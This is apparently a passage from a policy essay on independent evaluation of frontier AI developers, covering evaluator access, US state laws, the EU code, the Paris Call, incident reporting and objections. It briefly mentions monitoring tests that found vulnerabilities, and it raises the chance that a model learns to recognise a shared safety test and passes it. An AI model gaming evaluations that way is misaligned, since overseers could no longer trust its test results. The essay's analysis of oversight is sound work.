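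The outsiders were still useful despite these restrictions. OpenAI twice invited the investigators back and gave them a more complete set of transcripts after they pointed out gaps. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had argued that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automated research. In its May *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, METR said it did not think the report adequately supported this conclusion. METR also lists two three-week tests of internal monitoring, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, and both uncovered new vulnerabilities. So an evaluator can publicly disagree with a company it depends on, but the company doesn't have to act on the evaluator's findings.

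Government testers depend less on the companies for money. The UK's AI Security Institute, for example, is publicly funded, but it still depends on developers' agreement to test unreleased models, and it can't block a release.

### What the laws leave to the developer

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) describes California's law as trusting companies to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence, while giving government bodies the power to check their claims. New York's law, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, requires the same kind of safety framework, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Both states make large developers disclose how much they involved outside evaluators, but neither requires an outside audit. Earlier drafts of the New York law did, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations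 (RAISE Act)*. The final version charges developers for the cost of oversight. A compulsory fee is a safer way to fund a watchdog than free access, because the company can't withdraw the fee after a bad report.

In July 2026 Illinois became the first state to require yearly audits by an independent third party (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). The audits begin in 2028. According to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, the auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee may not depend on the result. But the developer still hires the auditor and writes the safety framework that the auditor checks.

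The European Commission (2025) says that developers of the most advanced models can comply with the EU's AI Act by following the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The chapter calls for outside evaluators, but the developer appoints them. It also allows exceptions, for example if the developer has searched for a qualified evaluator and found none.

The Paris Call is a declaration that governments and AI companies signed on 9 November 2026. Developers promised to support outside evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", according to Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). Under the same sentence, this support should be consistent with existing practices, so a signatory could carry on as before. The promise to build ways of shutting models down, even during training, is more concrete, but the developer would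 control the shutdown.

| Arrangement | Who chooses the evaluator? | Who sets the scope? | What can the developer do about the result? |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol | OpenAI, by agreement with METR | METR, within the access OpenAI gave | Block conclusions that rely on non-public information |
| METR's four-company pilot | Each company, by agreeing to take part | METR, within the access each company gave | Redact its own information, or drop out unannounced |
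| Hugging Face investigation | OpenAI | OpenAI set the dates, and the questions were fixed | Redact non-public information |
| EU code | The developer | Partly the code | Disregard it, but answer to the Commission |
| California and New York | The developer, if it wants one | The developer | Disregard it, but disclose how far outsiders were involved |
| Illinois, from 2028 | The developer, within limits on financial ties | The law, though the developer writes the framework | Disagree, but publish a summary |
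| Paris Call | The developer | Not settled | Disregard it without legal penalty |

In every case the developer chooses the evaluator or can decline to take part. An experiment in Gujarat, India, suggests that this matters. Factories there normally chose and paid their own pollution auditors. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues, 2013) studied 473 plants. For about half of them, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund and had some of their readings checked. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the pollution limit, and the plants they audited then polluted less.

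The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much the random assignment contributed. Pollution audits are also easier to check than AI audits, because a second inspector can repeat a pollution reading, but there is no agreed way to measure how dangerous an AI model is. The experiment is still good evidence that auditors are more honest when their next job doesn't depend on pleasing the client. Illinois could go further by having the state assign auditors from an approved list.

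Courts are even more independent, and opposing lawyers can question a company's experts, as they did in the Macondo litigation. But courts usually act after the harm, and the threat of damages deters a company less if the harm could exceed everything it owns. Individuals can't sue under New York's law, according to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, so enforcement depends on public officials.

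### Warning other companies

Incident reporting can expose a shared weakness before it causes a second accident. Developers must report serious incidents within 72 hours in New York and 15 days in California. The New York report must give the date, explain why the incident qualifies, describe it briefly and state whether it involved a model in internal use.

This takes few resources and is enough to count incidents and show officials where to look, but not to find the cause. METR has said a full investigation of an AI agent's misbehaviour could take weeks or months, The Decoder reports. Investigators would need to trace the behaviour back through the model's training and check whether the planned fixes would work.

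State reports also go to officials, not to other developers. California's emergency services office only has to publish an anonymised summary each year. The Macondo crew needed Transocean's warning from the North Sea within four months, in a form that drillers would read. The Paris Call proposes faster alerts, including between companies, but commits its signatories only to exploring whether a new mechanism would help. Companies may also report less if they expect punishment or bad publicity as a result. Wijk and colleagues admitted they kept this in mind when drafting and redacting their report, because they didn't want to discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again.

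### The case against more outside control

The simplest objection is cost. Wijk and colleagues used about $400,000 worth of free computing in their six days at OpenAI. That is little for OpenAI but could be prohibitive for a small developer. The usual answer is to cover only the most capable models. The drafters of the EU code's safety chapter assumed it would apply to only about 5 to 15 companies, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *AI Act Documents*.

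Secrecy is a more serious concern, because every outsider with access is another person who could leak a trade secret or a dangerous method. METR sorts information into six levels of confidentiality, and researchers discuss the most sensitive projects only by codename. Even so, it had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but the danger of a leak remains. Evaluators can reduce it by working on the developer's premises, as Wijk and colleagues did, though the developer then controls what they see.

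There are also too few experts. *Illinois Ordered an Audit of AI Developers. Who Will Do It?* (Malackowski and Malackowski, 2026) argues that the profession the Illinois law describes does not yet exist. Haggstrom, in *The situation we are in*, quotes a warning that METR and other independent groups feel "woefully under-resourced" for the work companies and governments ask of them. But METR raised about $71 million in commitments in six months, and a legal requirement for audits would give more people a reason to train for the work.

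Until they do, the same few people will evaluate almost everyone. METR has worked with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so anything it habitually misses could go unnoticed at all four. People also move between evaluators, companies and government. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* has since joined Anthropic, another OpenAI, and a third the California office that receives incident reports. These moves spread knowledge, but they may also lead all three groups to share the same assumptions.

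Delay is harder to answer because it comes from independence itself. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a company's reviewers and an outside team each miss 20 percent of dangerous models. If their mistakes are unrelated, both miss only 4 percent. If the outsiders rely on the company's evidence, they might miss 80 percent of the models that the company's reviewers missed, and 16 percent would get past both. So the outsiders need their own evidence. But suppose each team also objects wrongly to 10 percent of safe models. If either can stop a release and their mistakes are unrelated, they will hold up 19 percent of safe models:

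1 − (0.9 × 0.9) = 0.19

Two teams that made the same mistakes would hold up only 10 percent. Extra false alarms are therefore one drawback of using independent reviewers, and a company has to decide whether catching more dangerous models is worth the delay. Evaluators can shorten the delay by starting earlier. METR designed its four-company exercise to run periodically rather than wait for a release, so outsiders could already know a company's systems by the time a new model is ready.

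### Why common rules might help

If only one company tests for longer, it may lose customers to one that doesn't. In another invented example, a company and its only rival each choose between longer testing and immediate release. A company gains 3 points from longer testing because it avoids accidents. A company that releases first gains 5 points, and the other loses 5. The table gives the company's score.

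| | Rival tests for longer | Rival releases now |
|---|---|---|
| Company tests for longer | 3 | −2 |
| Company releases now | 5 | 0 |

The company scores 2 points more by releasing now, whatever its rival does. The rival faces the same choice, so both release and get 0, although both would have got 3 if they had tested for longer. A penalty of more than 2 points for skipping the tests makes testing the better choice for both. If the regulator catches only half the offenders, the penalty has to be more than 4 points. Common rules can therefore relieve the pressure to release early, which one company's restraint cannot do, but only if somebody can check that the tests took place.

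Some of the companies say they want common rules. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI and Anthropic both backed the Illinois law, and that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has called for globally accepted testing standards. Their support could be sincere, but the rules could also give them an advantage, because large companies can afford audits more easily than their smaller competitors.

Critics answer that the rules will not bind the rivals who matter most. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign the Paris Call (Stanciuc, 2026, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*), and the French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked enforcement power. Unlike a declaration, a law can cover Google and Meta without their agreement, but it can't easily reach a developer in China that doesn't sell its models in the places that pass such laws. This gap matters less the further behind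 that developer is, since a rival a year behind puts much less pressure on a company running a two-month test than one that is nearly level.

American companies also object to following different rules in each state. A bipartisan draft bill in Congress would have required audits of the leading developers twice a year but frozen state laws on AI development for three years, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026). Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI. By September Congress had not passed a comprehensive framework. A single federal rule would put the same demands on every American developer, but if it was weak, no state could make up for it during the freeze.

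Common rules can also give every developer the same weakness. If every developer has to pass the same test, a model that learns to recognise that test could get past every developer. Shared industry guidance on testing blowout preventers had the same problem. A law could require every developer to undergo testing and set the consequences of failure, while letting several evaluators design their own tests. The results would then be harder to compare, and the signatories of the Paris Call want evaluators to publish findings in a standard format so that people can compare them.
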